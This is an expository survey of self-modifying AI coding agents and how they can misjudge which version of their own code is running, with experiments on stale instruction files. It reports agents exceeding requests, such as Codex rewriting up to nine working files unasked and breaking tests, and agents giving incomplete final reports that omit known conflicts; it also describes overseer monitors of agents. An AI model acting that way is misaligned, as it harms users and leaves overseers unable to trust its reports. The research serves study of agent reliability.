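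An agent could easily repair a tool, call it to test the repair, get the old result, and wrongly conclude that the new code was faulty. Robeyns and colleagues prepared for this in SICA by including an overseer, a language model that checks on the agent every 30 seconds by default. The overseer's prompt tells it to intervene immediately if an agent working on its own code tries to test a tool "using its own running code", and to have the agent launch a new agent or write a test script instead.

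This instruction is the best evidence from the four projects that developers took the confusion seriously, but they could have added it as a precaution even if the confusion never occurred. The protection is also imperfect, because the sub-agent that wrote the feature made a tool call about every 16 seconds in the published log, so an agent could act on a misleading test before the overseer noticed.

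The old and new code at least remain separate. The project's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent*, shows a separate folder of agent code for each version. Its commands for starting the agent and testing a new one also use different folders, so the agent probably edits a working copy. One process is therefore unlikely to mix old and new modules, which was the danger with reloading in the KiCad exchange.

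A new version starts with a fresh process and a fresh context, but it can still inherit mistakes. In the log, the agent read the project's documentation and a description of the current version before choosing an improvement, then updated the description and the change log afterwards. Suppose a version writes a new tool, forgets to connect it to the rest of the code, and records it as finished. The next version would read that it has this tool when it doesn't, and restarting again wouldn't correct the error.

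### The Darwin Gödel Machine: a parent and its child

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses a parent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working children. The parent then produces a child. One of the improvements that Zhang and colleagues report was to the file editor. The first agent could only view or overwrite a whole file, whereas later agents could view selected lines and replace a particular piece of text. An edit of this kind goes through the following steps:

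1. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one improvement, written as a GitHub issue, the usual form for requesting a change to a software project.
2. The parent receives the issue as a coding task and changes the code.
3. The system starts the child and gives it ten tasks to check that it can still edit code.
4. A child that passes takes 50 more tasks and joins the archive.

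While the parent writes the new editor, it still has to use the old one. If it tries to view only lines 10 to 25 because it has just written that option, it makes an early error by assuming the edit has already taken effect.

The form of the request may make this error less likely. o1 is told to write an issue that a software engineer could implement from the repository. The parent receives the repository's location, the issue and information about testing, as it would for any other coding task. It may therefore treat the code as somebody else's and have no reason to expect its own tools to change. An agent that knew it was improving itself would be more likely to make the error.

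The algorithm treats the parent and child as separate agents, and the parent remains in the archive for later use, so its original code must be kept somewhere. If the parent edits a separate copy, its own process can't pick up the edits. If it edits the files its process started from, a module it hasn't yet imported could load in its edited form, and the parent would then run a mixture of old and new code. The published pseudocode allows either arrangement.

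The child has no memory of using the old editor, so it is unlikely to make a late error about it. Each tool supplies its own description and the function that does the work, so a fresh start should load the two together. This avoids the problem in Cursor, where new code ran behind an old tool list. But according to the prompt for o1, more complex tools may need explicit instructions elsewhere in the agent's code. If the parent changes such a tool without updating those instructions, the child starts with a wrong description of its own tool.

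A parent that tests its work can also run into the KiCad problem. The first agent's command line keeps its state between commands, and the tool's description suggests starting servers in the background. If the parent starts a draft of the child as a server, then edits the code and queries the same server, it is testing the earlier draft.

Only 51.3% of the agents generated in the main experiment retained basic editing ability. Discarding the others keeps broken agents out of the archive but doesn't show why they broke. A parent that misread a test of its old tool and then damaged correct code would produce the same kind of failure as a parent that wrote bad code in the first place.

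The best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, rose from 20% to 50% over 80 iterations. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* describes a successor that outperformed earlier self-improving coding agents in less computing time by estimating which agents will have the best descendants.

### Gödel Agent: changing code in memory

Gödel Agent modifies itself instead of creating a successor. It uses *monkey patching*, which means replacing a function or class in a running program's memory. For example, it can replace its solver, the function that answers maths problems.

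1. It reads its current code from memory.
2. The language model chooses a sequence of actions, such as replacing the solver and then evaluating it.
3. The agent writes a new solver into memory under the old name.
4. The evaluation calls the solver by name and so runs the new one.
5. The agent's main function calls itself to begin the next round.

The last step is needed because the agent can also edit the main function. A Python function that is already running carries on with its old instructions, even if a new function has taken over its name. An ordinary loop inside the old function could therefore go on running the old code indefinitely. Yin and colleagues have the function call itself instead, and that call finds the new version. They write the process as

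π(t+1), I(t+1) = I(t)[π(t), I(t), r(t), g],

where π is the solver, I is the procedure for making improvements, r is the latest score and g is the goal. Version t of the procedure produces version t+1 of both itself and the solver.

Edits to the solver and to the improvement procedure can therefore take effect at different times. A new solver can run at the next evaluation, perhaps in the same round, while the old procedure has already chosen the remaining actions for that round. An agent that has just rewritten its procedure would be wrong to assume that the new one chose its next action. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes *Hyperagents*, a 2026 system, as also letting an agent edit its improvement procedure, so this timing question isn't unique to Gödel Agent.

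Editing in memory also reverses the usual situation, because the program runs new code while the file stays old. The agent can run commands, so it could open the file, find the old solver, and wrongly conclude that its edit had not taken effect, which would be a late error. If the program later stopped and restarted from the file, the new solver would be gone. An agent with saved notes about its improvements could then make an early error by believing it still had the new solver.

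The first of these mistakes is less likely because the inspection tool reads from memory and the agent's prompt identifies the solver by its location in the running program. However, old code listings can stay in the context alongside newer ones because the agent's history keeps growing, which Yin and colleagues identify as the main source of cost. The prompt forbids changing the inputs any function accepts or the form of its output, so old calls should still work, although the agent may be wrong about what they now do.

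Monkey patching carries the same risk as the reloading that the KiCad developer agent advised against, because any part of the program that saved a direct reference to the old function will keep using it.

An error in the middle of a sequence stops the remaining actions, and the agent begins a new round with the error message. The pseudocode doesn't undo completed actions, so only part of a planned change could be live, though the prompt suggests restoring the original state if a fault persists. In 100 trials on a maths benchmark, 4% ended unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken its own improvement procedure. Performance dropped temporarily in 92% and finished below its starting point in 14%. These figures are evidence that bad edits took effect, but they provide little evidence about whether the agent knew which edits were live.

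### Live-SWE-agent: a new process for every command

Live-SWE-agent has the simplest arrangement. Its tools are scripts, and its control loop never changes. It runs each command in a new subshell, a temporary command-line process. After most commands, the scaffold returns the output with a reminder to consider whether a new tool would help. The agent created an average of 3.28 tools per task in a sample of 50 tasks.

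One tool that Xia and colleagues describe is a search script that shows only the first 20 matches. If the agent removes that limit, the change takes effect the next time it runs the script, whereas the same fix in the earlier example took effect only after a restart 20 steps later.

The agent can still be wrong about the script in several ways. The edit may have failed. Xia and colleagues point out that sed, a standard command for editing text, reports success even if it can't find the text it was supposed to replace, so the agent may think it has changed the file when it hasn't. If the file is one of its own tools, the agent makes an early error, and a fresh launch won't help because the stored version hasn't changed. The agent's own editing tools often print a warning when they can't find the text. But when a command produces 10,000 characters or more, the scaffold shows only the first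 and last 5,000, which could hide the warning.

The agent may also remember an old way of calling the script. The scaffold doesn't give the model an updated list of its homemade tools, so the model relies on its earlier messages unless it reads the script again. Suppose the agent changes an editing script to count lines from 0 instead of 1. Its earlier calls are still in the context, and the model may copy them. A call in the old style would run without an error message but change the wrong line. That mistake would show up late and be harder to notice than a call with an option that no longer exists.

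Finally, the agent may run the wrong file. A change of directory lasts for only one command, and the prompt includes a warning about this. An agent could move to another folder and rewrite its search script there, but its next command would start in the default folder and could run an older script of the same name. Using full paths would prevent this.

Tools currently last for one task, so an agent can't carry outdated beliefs about them into the next. Xia and colleagues hope to save useful tools and lessons for later tasks. An agent could then load a script along with a lesson about an older version of it.

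### Why benchmark scores would not reveal the error

Robeyns and colleagues, Yin and colleagues, and Xia and colleagues report no case in which an agent was wrong about which version of its code was running. Zhang and colleagues report none in their account of the method and main results.

The SICA log contains the closest thing to a recorded case. Two reasoning sub-agents each reported updating the agent's description file and change log, but the SICA log lists only one message and no tool calls for each. The sub-agent that wrote the feature made those updates about five minutes later. The log shows only the first few words of each message, so the rest may have made clear that these were suggestions. If the two sub-agents meant that they had already made the updates, they were wrong about what was on disk. That would be close to an early error, except that neither had made an edit that could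 take effect.

A table by Xia and colleagues comparing the computing time of self-improving agents lists hours for the Darwin Gödel Machine but "infinite loop" for SICA. An agent that kept testing an old tool while rewriting the new one could get stuck like this, but many other faults could also cause a loop.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that the error is rare. In SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the confusion would arise in the parent agent, which does the editing, but the benchmarks score the child agent it produces. The parent might waste half an hour testing its own old tool and still write a good child. SICA counts time and cost, but only for the benchmark tasks.

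Even where confusion did lower a score, the drop would be hard to distinguish from chance or the effect of an unhelpful edit. SICA's fourth edit simplified the tests for one component, which Robeyns and colleagues say was meant to make maintenance easier. The resulting version solved 38% of 50 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 22% or less for every earlier version. Later versions never fell below 27%, so some of the gain was probably real, but it is hard to see how simpler tests could have caused it. With 50 tasks and a success rate near 40%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points if the tasks are independent, so an edit that the agent never connected to the rest of its code could easily appear to help or do harm. Randomised tests of single edits could separate real effects from chance.

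Live-SWE-agent solved 76% of a 50-task sample with tools it made itself and 62% without them. That gain could hide occasional mistakes in using the tools. An agent that sometimes called a script in an outdated way, saw an error message and tried again would lose a step or two but might still solve the task.

The logs would be much more informative than the scores. The README for *Darwin Gödel Machine* links to all the model outputs from the paper's experiments, and SICA saves a record of each editing session. A researcher could search these for calls in which a parent uses its own editor with an option that exists only in the code it has just written. Such a call would be good evidence of an early error, especially if the parent's next message expressed surprise that the option didn't work.

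## Agents in service that replace their own code

The research systems in the previous section change themselves between benchmark tasks. An agent in service changes its code while it has users, open conversations and saved memories. The conversations and memories normally carry over to the new version, including any remarks about the old version that are now outdated.

Three designs from 2026 replace an agent's code in different ways. MOSS replaces the whole container in which the agent runs. Ouroboros commits changes to its own repository and then runs the new code. DeepSeek Harness, an agent program made of plugins, can replace a plugin inside a running process. A fourth system, Linglong Agent Service, can repair a program's source code but leaves the running program unchanged. None of these projects measured what an agent believed about its running version, so the likely effects on belief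 are inferred from how each design works.

### MOSS: from a bad answer to a new container

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe a system that rewrites the scaffold of OpenClaw. The agent that talks to the user doesn't write the new code. MOSS gives that job to a separate coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, while the user's agent can start the process, check its progress and read the plans, code changes and build logs. A successful cycle goes as follows:

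1. **Evidence.** A scheduled job scans recent conversations for poor answers, and the user can also flag one. MOSS collects the failures in a batch, which it closes at eight excerpts by default.
2. **Edit.** The coding agent locates the fault, plans a repair and writes it as a single commit. Review stages can reject the plan or the code.
3. **Build.** MOSS builds a candidate image from the changed code.
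4. **Trial.** Temporary containers start from that image, and the agent in each one repeats the failed tasks several times. They have no access to the user's saved data.
5. **Verdict.** MOSS compares the new answers with the original ones and decides whether to accept the candidate, try again or give up.
6. **Consent.** MOSS notifies the user's agent that a new version is ready, then waits for the user to approve it.
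7. **Swap.** A supervisor replaces the old container with one started from the candidate image. Conversations, memories, passwords and settings are on a separate disk volume, which the new container uses unchanged.
8. **Health probe.** For up to 90 seconds, the supervisor checks every five seconds that the container is running, that its regular heartbeat signal is recent and that two status commands succeed. Three passes in a row confirm the swap.
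9. **Rollback.** If the new container doesn't pass, the supervisor goes back to the last image that worked.
10. **Announcement.** The supervisor sends a message that the swap succeeded or that it rolled back. The agent receives it on its next turn, in whichever version is now running.

The supervisor has to run outside the container because the swap stops every process inside it, and a process must remain to start the new container, run the health probe and roll back if needed. The supervisor also records the last good image separately from the swap request, so an outdated request can't cause a loop of rollbacks.

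MOSS is unusual because the process that carries out the swap announces the result after checking the new container. In the KiCad exchange, the agent using the tool had to work out from misplaced symbols whether a fix was live.

### What the rise in score measures

Cai and colleagues tested one cycle on four tasks, which were two business problems in both Chinese and English. The agent had been giving incomplete answers, partly because it bundled several lookups into one shell command and the scaffold then mixed up the results. The repair added 177 lines in three files. It blocks such commands and adds a hint when a result covers several items.

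The average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61 out of 1, with three trials per task. Only one task averaged at least the pass mark of 0.75. The failures and the final test came from the same four tasks, so the result is good evidence that MOSS can repair a known fault but much weaker evidence that it improves the agent in general.

The grader marked answers about support tickets and stock levels, so an agent could have scored full marks without knowing that its code had changed. The consent step was also automatic in this test, so the agent never had to tell a user which version was running.

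This repair may still help correct a late error. Old conversations survive the swap, so the agent could copy a bundled command from one of them. The new code would reject the command, and because the old code would have run it, the rejection would be evidence that the new code is running. Most repairs don't give the agent such a clear signal.

### Ouroboros: from a commit to a running agent

In *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026), the agent usually writes the changes itself. Its repository holds its control loop, tools, prompts, memory handling and review code, and the agent can edit all of these if its owner has chosen a mode that permits it. As in MOSS, a launcher and supervisor outside the editable code start and stop the agent.

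A change first goes through automatic checks. Ouroboros then computes a fingerprint of the proposed edits, a short code that changes if the edits do, and several models review them. It computes the fingerprint again before committing and abandons the commit if the two differ. This ensures that the committed version is the one the models reviewed, but it doesn't show which version is running.

The launcher puts the commit into effect by starting a process from it. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't explain in detail how a restart loads a commit, but they list commit and restart as separate tools, so the old process presumably keeps running for a while after the new code is in the repository. If the agent tried out a repaired tool during that interval, it could assume too early that the new code was running, as an agent might after editing a tool server and forgetting to restart it.

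Ouroboros rereads its constitution, a file of standing principles, from disk on every task loop. If one commit changed both the constitution and the code, the agent could follow the new principles while still running the old code.

A restart preserves the agent's constitution, identity profile, working notes, chronicle of past events, project memories, review records and Git history. The Git history records what the agent committed, but the agent could consult it and still be wrong about which code is running. Each commit also raises the version number, but this would help only if the running process reported the number it started with.

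### Hope: 1,085 commits and no recorded version fault

Hope is the longest-running publicly documented Ouroboros agent. Between February and 6 August 2026, it ran for 161 days, dealt with about 3,600 people and had 1,085 commits that changed its own code, nearly seven a day. The agent wrote 94.2% of those commits.

Razzhigaev and colleagues record no case in which Hope was wrong about which version of its code was running. That is mildly encouraging given the number of commits, but they describe only two of Hope's repairs in any detail. They also report 659 recurrences across 40 classes of failure but do not list the classes, so a version fault could be among them.

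One of the two repairs shows how hard such a fault might be to recognise. Hope's reviews of its own code kept stopping with an error that suggested the model was unavailable, when in fact Hope had assembled more material than fitted in the model's context. If an old process had still been running after the repair, it would have produced the same misleading error, and Hope could reasonably have blamed the model provider instead of its own outdated code.

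The closest recorded fault comes from benchmark work with Ouroboros, not from Hope. Resetting a virtual machine gave it a new network address, but the working phase kept using the old one, so parallel runs could act on the wrong machine. The developers fixed this by publishing and checking the address after every reset. The agent had not edited its own code, and its belief about the address is inferred from the one it used. Still, like MOSS's announcement, the fix passes on the new state as soon as it changes.

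Ouroboros also scored 86.97% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks. Self-modification was off in those runs, so the score is no evidence about whether an agent keeps track of its own changes.

### Replacing a plugin inside a running process

A restart interrupts current work and discards anything that exists only in the process's memory. Many programs still rely on restarts. In the code editor Visual Studio Code, removing an extension that contains code requires restarting the process that runs all the extensions, and 87 of the 100 most-installed extensions contain code. For an agent that changes itself many times a day, the interruptions could add up.

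*A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* (Shi, Zhang and Cui, 2026) proposes a framework, Cordis, for replacing one component while the others keep running. Cordis has to meet two requirements. *Temporal composability* means that when a component is removed, the system can undo everything the component did to its shared surroundings. *Spatial composability* means that components declare what they depend on, and the system starts and stops them as those dependencies become available or unavailable.

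Suppose a search plugin has added a tool to the agent's list, opened a database connection and started a timer. If the system loaded a new copy of the plugin without undoing these steps, the list could still point to the old function and the timer could still call it. Cordis therefore stores an undo action for each step. If the plugin took steps e₁, e₂ and e₃, with undo actions u₁, u₂ and u₃, then

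unloading = u₃, then u₂, then u₁.

Cordis doesn't check that an undo action really reverses its step, so the plugin's author has to get this right.

Other plugins may depend on the search plugin. If a report-writing plugin has declared that it needs search, Cordis replaces the search plugin in this order:

1. The old search plugin stops counting as available, though its functions stay in place for now.
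2. The report plugin shuts down. It can still use the old search functions while it does so.
3. The search plugin waits for this to finish, then undoes its own steps.
4. The new search plugin loads.
5. The report plugin starts again and connects to the new search plugin.

Shi and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, the system settles into the same state as if it had started with the final set of plugins. This would prevent the mixture of old and new code that the KiCad developer agent feared from reloading modules. But the guarantee depends on plugins reaching each other only through Cordis, and there are two ways for a plugin to keep an old reference:

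- It may have reached another plugin's internals through a global variable or a closure. Cordis has no record of this dependency and won't restart the plugin when the other one changes.
- The search plugin may overwrite its own search function without unloading. Cordis recognises a replacement by the identity of the plugin that provides a function, and here the identity stays the same. Dependents keep using the function they received when they started.

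A dependent can also restart correctly but still rely on incorrect assumptions about the new plugin. If the new search function expects different arguments, a report plugin written for the old one may fail or give wrong results.

Cordis can watch source files and replace the affected plugins when someone edits a file. If a new module fails to load, Cordis restores the old ones. This catches a syntax error, but a module that loads properly and returns wrong answers stays in service. Some modules can't be replaced this way, and editing them triggers a full restart.

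The practical evidence comes from Koishi, a chatbot framework that has more than 4,000 plugins and runs on an earlier version of Cordis. Koishi shows that plugin authors can work with this approach at scale, but it provides no evidence about agents that edit their own plugins.

### DeepSeek Harness: correct tools, old conversation

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek Harness as an early example of an agent that can change parts of itself while running. Its models, tools, storage, control loop and user interface are all plugins that Cordis loads and unloads. In Creator mode, a developer or an agent can inspect the running system, test a temporary plugin in memory and save a combination of plugins for later sessions. DeepSeek describes the program as a developer preview.

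An agent in Creator mode could have a much better view of its running version than one that can only read files, but the conversation may still be out of date. According to noze's *DeepSeek Harness*, unloading a plugin removes whatever it registered, while the session log only grows. If the harness removes a search tool, the tool list can be correct while the log still contains 20 successful calls to that tool.

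A plugin that an agent tests in memory and never saves would disappear at shutdown, as Gödel Agent's edits do. Resuming the session would restore the log of the test but not the plugin, so an agent that relied on the log would make an error soon after resuming.

### Linglong: repaired source, unrepaired process

*Linglong Agent Service* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) describes a debugger that a program calls when it catches an error. The debugger sends an agent the error and the values of nearby variables. The agent can request more from the live process and then edit the source file. By default, the agent's instructions call for a test that fails before the edit and passes afterwards.

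Linglong has no mechanism for loading the repair into the failed process, which keeps the code it has already loaded, or for completing the call that failed. The instructions also forbid the agent to restart the program on its own initiative or to reload modules to create an appearance of recovery. Repeating a failed call can be dangerous. If the call charged a customer before it failed, a second attempt could charge the customer again.

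The agent here is repairing another program, so its own tools don't change. An agent that used the same debugger on its own tool server would face the KiCad problem. A test in a new process would run the repaired function and pass, but the debugger's evaluation tool, which works inside the failed process, would run the old function and give the old result. An agent that understood this difference could use the evaluation tool to check which version of the function that process was running.

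The debugger can also stop alerting the agent while the fault continues. It groups errors by type and location and starts only one diagnosis per group in each process. If the old process fails again in the same way after the edit, the debugger only adds one to a counter. The agent could easily take the lack of an alert as evidence that its repair was live. It could check the counter to see whether the error had recurred.

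Zhang and Jiang haven't measured how often an agent's repairs are correct. In their experiments, scripts made the decisions instead of a model, so the results also provide no evidence about what an agent would believe after a repair.

### Can old and new code run together?

| Design | Can old and new code run together? | Does the agent learn the outcome? | Does rollback correct what it was told? |
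|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS | Only in separate containers during trials | Yes, from a message on its next turn | In the conversation, but not in saved memories |
| Ouroboros | The old process may run after the new commit | It knows about the commit, but may have to check what is running | The code goes back; saved notes may not |
| Cordis and DeepSeek Harness | Yes, if a plugin keeps an old reference or the system runs two versions on purpose | Dependent plugins restart; the model depends on what the harness shows it | Registrations go back, but text already sent does not |
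| Linglong's debugger | Yes, the old process runs beside the repaired file | It sees the test result, but no sign of recovery in the failed process | Does not arise, as no patch goes live |

MOSS separates old and new code most cleanly. Cai and colleagues decided against running two live versions side by side because the user's data belongs to a single instance. However, the new code inherits old data that may be incompatible with it, as the outdated plugin settings were in the OpenClaw upgrade.

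Developers sometimes want the old and new versions of a plugin to run at the same time. Shi and colleagues describe a gradual update in which an intermediary sends more and more calls to the new plugin while the old one finishes its work. The update is invisible to components that depend on the plugin, and they don't restart. If an agent makes two searches during the update, the old code might handle one and the new code the other. A probe would then identify only the version that handled that call. Zhou and colleagues argue that a harness must keep each active task tied to compatible plugin versions, which would at least prevent the version from changing mid-task.

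### Does the agent learn the outcome?

Of these designs, only MOSS is described as sending the agent a message about the result of a replacement. But after MOSS reports that a new version is ready, the old version keeps running until the user approves the swap. An agent that took "ready" to mean "live" would wrongly believe it was already running the new version, possibly for days.

A shorter gap follows the swap. The supervisor needs three passes at five-second intervals, so the new container runs for at least ten seconds before the announcement. Cai and colleagues don't describe holding back users' messages during the probe. If a user wrote then, the agent might answer with the new code while still assuming that the old code was running, though this error would usually be brief.

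OpenClaw can also have several conversations open, each with its own history. A message in one doesn't necessarily reach the others, so the same agent could be right about its version in one conversation and wrong in another.

The Cordis framework notifies the plugins that depend on a change, which is enough to keep the software consistent. The model doesn't depend on plugins in the same sense, so a harness could restart every affected plugin correctly and still leave the model with an old tool description, as Cursor did.

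### Does rollback correct what the agent was told?

Suppose MOSS installs a version whose search tool has no limit on the number of matches. During the health probe, the agent uses the tool and saves a memory that the limit is gone. The probe then fails, and the supervisor restores the old image. The announcement corrects the current conversation, but the supervisor doesn't change the disk volume that contains the memory. An agent that reads the memory a week later could assume that a search returns everything when it returns only the first 20 matches. Tallam's experiment suggests that this is a realistic concern, because much of an agent's changed behaviour persisted through its memories after a restoration.

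Zhou and colleagues write that a rollback has to restore search indexes, links between components and saved plugin combinations as well as the visible code or memory. Ouroboros has a separate path for restoring an earlier reviewed version, but Razzhigaev and colleagues don't say that it corrects the agent's notes. After finding outdated lessons in a memory benchmark, they recommend labelling memories with the time and subject they apply to. Labelling the agent's notes with the running version would serve the same purpose.

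Shi and colleagues distinguish changes inside a system, which it can roll back, from data that has left it, which it can't. A tool description that the harness has already sent to a model provider has left the system in this sense. They say a system can either hold data back until the change is certain to last, or send it and compensate afterwards if needed. MOSS compensates when it announces a rollback. If it also held back new memories until the health probe had passed, a failed version would leave fewer false notes behind.

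An agent with an incomplete undo history can undo the wrong edits. Linglong can run an agent's tools on another machine in the middle of a conversation, and each machine keeps its own record of edits. In one of Zhang and Jiang's tests, a script made an edit locally, then one on the remote machine, then another locally. Using undo twice on the local machine reversed both local edits and left the remote one in place. An agent that did this to withdraw its last two changes would lose the first edit, which it wanted to keep, and fail to remove the remote one.

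## Experiments with outdated instruction files

The systems in the previous section can leave an agent with old notes about code that has since changed. Two studies from late 2026 tested what coding agents do with outdated text in their instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. In both, the text described the agent's project and the agent hadn't written it, so the results are indirect evidence about stale self-models. But the experiments were controlled, and the researchers recorded both what the agents did and what the agents reported.

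Instruction files go out of date even in large, active projects. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) describe a file at Supabase that still listed version 18 of the React library for 13 days after the company moved its dashboard to version 19. In the Codex repository, an AGENTS.md file contained an instruction for 24 days to update a document that had already been deleted. According to *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026), 40.4% of the files in one sample had only one recorded change, but this does not by itself show that they were outdated.

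### Forty projects whose file contradicted the code

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight working modules, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Adding the feature meant choosing between two conventions at four or five points, such as displaying messages with print or recording them with logging, or storing money as whole cents or as decimal fractions. The existing code consistently used one convention and the instruction file prescribed the other. The feature request mentioned neither.

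There were 16 kinds of choice, and each appeared in both directions. For example, in some projects the file prescribed print and the code used logging, and in others the reverse. A model's general preference for logging therefore couldn't explain the overall result.

The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each worked on every project twice with the instruction file alone and twice with an extra sentence about which source takes precedence, for a total of 320 runs. A script classified each choice in the new code as matching the instruction file, the existing code or neither. Claude Opus 5.5 then judged from each run's closing message whether the agent had pointed out that the file and the code disagreed. Xu and Wu didn't tell this judge which runs had included the extra sentence.

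| Result | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices matching the file, without the sentence | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Choices matching the code, without the sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Choices matching the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict, without the sentence | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, without the sentence | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

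The agents followed the file more often in some cases than in others. For choices about money and about configuration, Claude Code followed it less than half the time, so it seems to have weighed at least some of these rules instead of applying them automatically.

An earlier experiment found an even stronger effect. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents a written standard that contradicted the existing code. The agents followed the standard on every contested decision in all 39 trials, even when it prescribed the worse practice. In a further comparison, agents wrote the better form in 100% of decisions with a correct standard, 33% with no standard and 0% with a standard that prescribed the worse form, so on these tasks deleting the bad standard would have been better than keeping it.

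### Reporting a conflict without acting on it

Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs without the extra sentence, and in those 79 runs, 86.2% of its choices still matched the file. One reply listed four existing modules that used logging and other conventions "which go against CLAUDE.md". The agent described the code correctly but treated the code, not the file, as wrong.

The judge saw only the final reply, so Claude Code may sometimes have noticed the conflict after writing the new code. Even then, it finished the task without changing that code. Someone who read only these replies might reasonably think the agent had resolved the conflict.

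This makes an agent's beliefs harder to observe. Claude Code made a correct statement about the code and then acted as if the opposite were true. An observer who looked only at its actions would wrongly conclude that it was mistaken about the code, while one who looked only at its statements would wrongly expect its new code to follow the existing convention.

Codex's behavior was harder to interpret because in 60 runs it followed the file without mentioning a conflict, and its replies do not show whether it noticed one. In the other 20 runs, it rewrote existing code to match the file. The two replies that named a conflict must have come from those runs.

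### When Codex rewrote working code

Xu and Wu counted a run as a rewrite if it removed at least 20 lines from existing Python files. The median rewrite removed 198 lines from nine files, and the 20 rewrites came from 12 of the 40 projects.

An agent that changes code can also change the tests to keep them passing, so after each run Xu and Wu restored the project's original tests and ran them along with their own tests for the new feature. The original tests failed in 17 of the 20 rewrites. In one project, the code defined a task board's columns with a type called Column. AGENTS.md called for plain text constants, so Codex replaced the type, and the original tests could no longer import it.

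These failures show that the rewrites removed things other code could have relied on. Some rewritten projects may still have worked internally, because Codex might have updated all the code that used the old form. But nobody had asked for a migration, and a user who requested one new feature would have received changes to nine existing files, usually with no mention of the conflict that led to them.

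### One sentence about precedence

The extra sentence was in the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. It was an instruction to follow the existing code whenever code and documentation disagreed, and to point out each inconsistency in the final reply. With it, 91.4% of choices matched the code, up from 4.2%. Both agents reported conflicts in every run, neither rewrote existing code, and the test pass rate rose from 89.4% to 100% of runs. Some of the increase in reporting is unsurprising, since the agents were instructed to report inconsistencies.

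Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to how the instruction file and the code reach the model. Claude Code and Codex place the instruction file in a user message, as something to obey. The code arrives later, as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that a malicious web page or document can't take control of an agent. An outdated line in an instruction file therefore outranks the current code. Xu and Wu's explanation for why the extra sentence works is that it is also an instruction and deals with exactly this conflict.

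The explanation is plausible, but Xu and Wu did not test it by giving agents the same outdated text as tool output. In the experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, the standard was an ordinary file in the project, so the agents probably received it as tool output, and they still followed it. However, the tasks directed them to reread it, which may have given it the authority of an instruction. Emphatic wording doesn't seem to be necessary for agents to follow an instruction file. Claude Code introduces the file with a warning that its contents "OVERRIDE any default behavior", while Codex adds no warning and followed the file more often.

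The sentence also assumes that the code is right whenever it conflicts with the file, which isn't always true. Brown (2026), in *Your Agent Trusts a Stale CLAUDE.md Over Your Code*, quotes the developer Andreas Rau on a case where the file is right and the team wants to replace the code. If a team were halfway through a move from print to logging, an agent with this sentence would probably add more print statements. Xu and Wu did not test that case. The precedence rule is best seen as one check among several.

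### A test command that ran no tests

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied outdated paths in place of outdated conventions. They found three real lines in the instruction files of active projects, each of which had been correct until the code moved:

- In pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs, the line gave a command for running one group of tests. The tests had moved to another folder in July 2026.
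- In aghub, a Rust project, the line was part of a procedure for adding an agent, and named the folder where the new code belonged.
- In cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, the line gave the location of a particular piece of code.

The researchers prepared 22 tasks, each a bug that the project's own tests could detect. The agent received only a bug report and whatever instructions Claude Code loaded. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each attempted every task five to seven times under each of three conditions (outdated line, corrected line and line removed), for 732 runs in total. The table shows in how many runs the agent used the old path.

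| Line | Left outdated | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The difference between the lines probably comes more from the tasks than from the type of instruction. Every bug in pyflow needed a test run at the end, so agents nearly always reached the test command. No task in cog required the file that the outdated line named, so the line had no effect. In aghub, the agents used the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report was vague, but in 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function.

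The test command's failure was easy to miss. Because the folder no longer existed, pytest, the program that runs the tests, found none and exited with an error. But agents had usually added a second command, such as tail, to shorten the output. A shell normally reports whether the last command in such a chain succeeded, and tail had. In 64 of the 80 runs with the outdated command, at least one such call ran no tests, and Claude Code marked none of these calls as an error.

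In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated line, its first check of its own repair ran no tests. This never happened with the corrected line. The output Sonnet received included a message that no tests had run. Haiku often suppressed the error message. As in the KiCad exchange, the report of success was no evidence about what the agent was trying to check.

The errors were usually brief and added few tool calls. Sonnet used 7.8 calls per run with the outdated test command and 5.8 with the corrected one. Mehtiyev and colleagues treat this difference as exploratory because it is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. They couldn't detect a difference for Haiku, whose runs varied too much. Sonnet also used 7.8 calls when the line was missing, because it had to work out how to run the tests itself. So deleting this line, unlike deleting the bad coding standard,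 would not have helped.

Agents repaired the bug in nearly every run, whatever the instruction file contained. In four of the pyflow tasks, all 15 of Sonnet's patches were identical. As with the self-improving research agents, a score based only on the finished code would not have revealed the problem.

### Recovering without repairing the file

In 133 runs, an agent used the old path from an outdated line. It later reached the right place in 130 of them, typically within two calls, but mentioned the mismatch in its final reply in only 21. It never recommended correcting the line, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, so the outdated line would still have been there in the next session.

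What the agents reported depended on when they ran into trouble. When the bug report named the function, Sonnet usually discovered that the test folder was missing while checking its repair, and it mentioned this in 17 of 20 runs. When the bug report was vague, Sonnet discovered the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug, and mentioned it in none of the 20 runs. Perhaps the problem no longer seemed important by the end.

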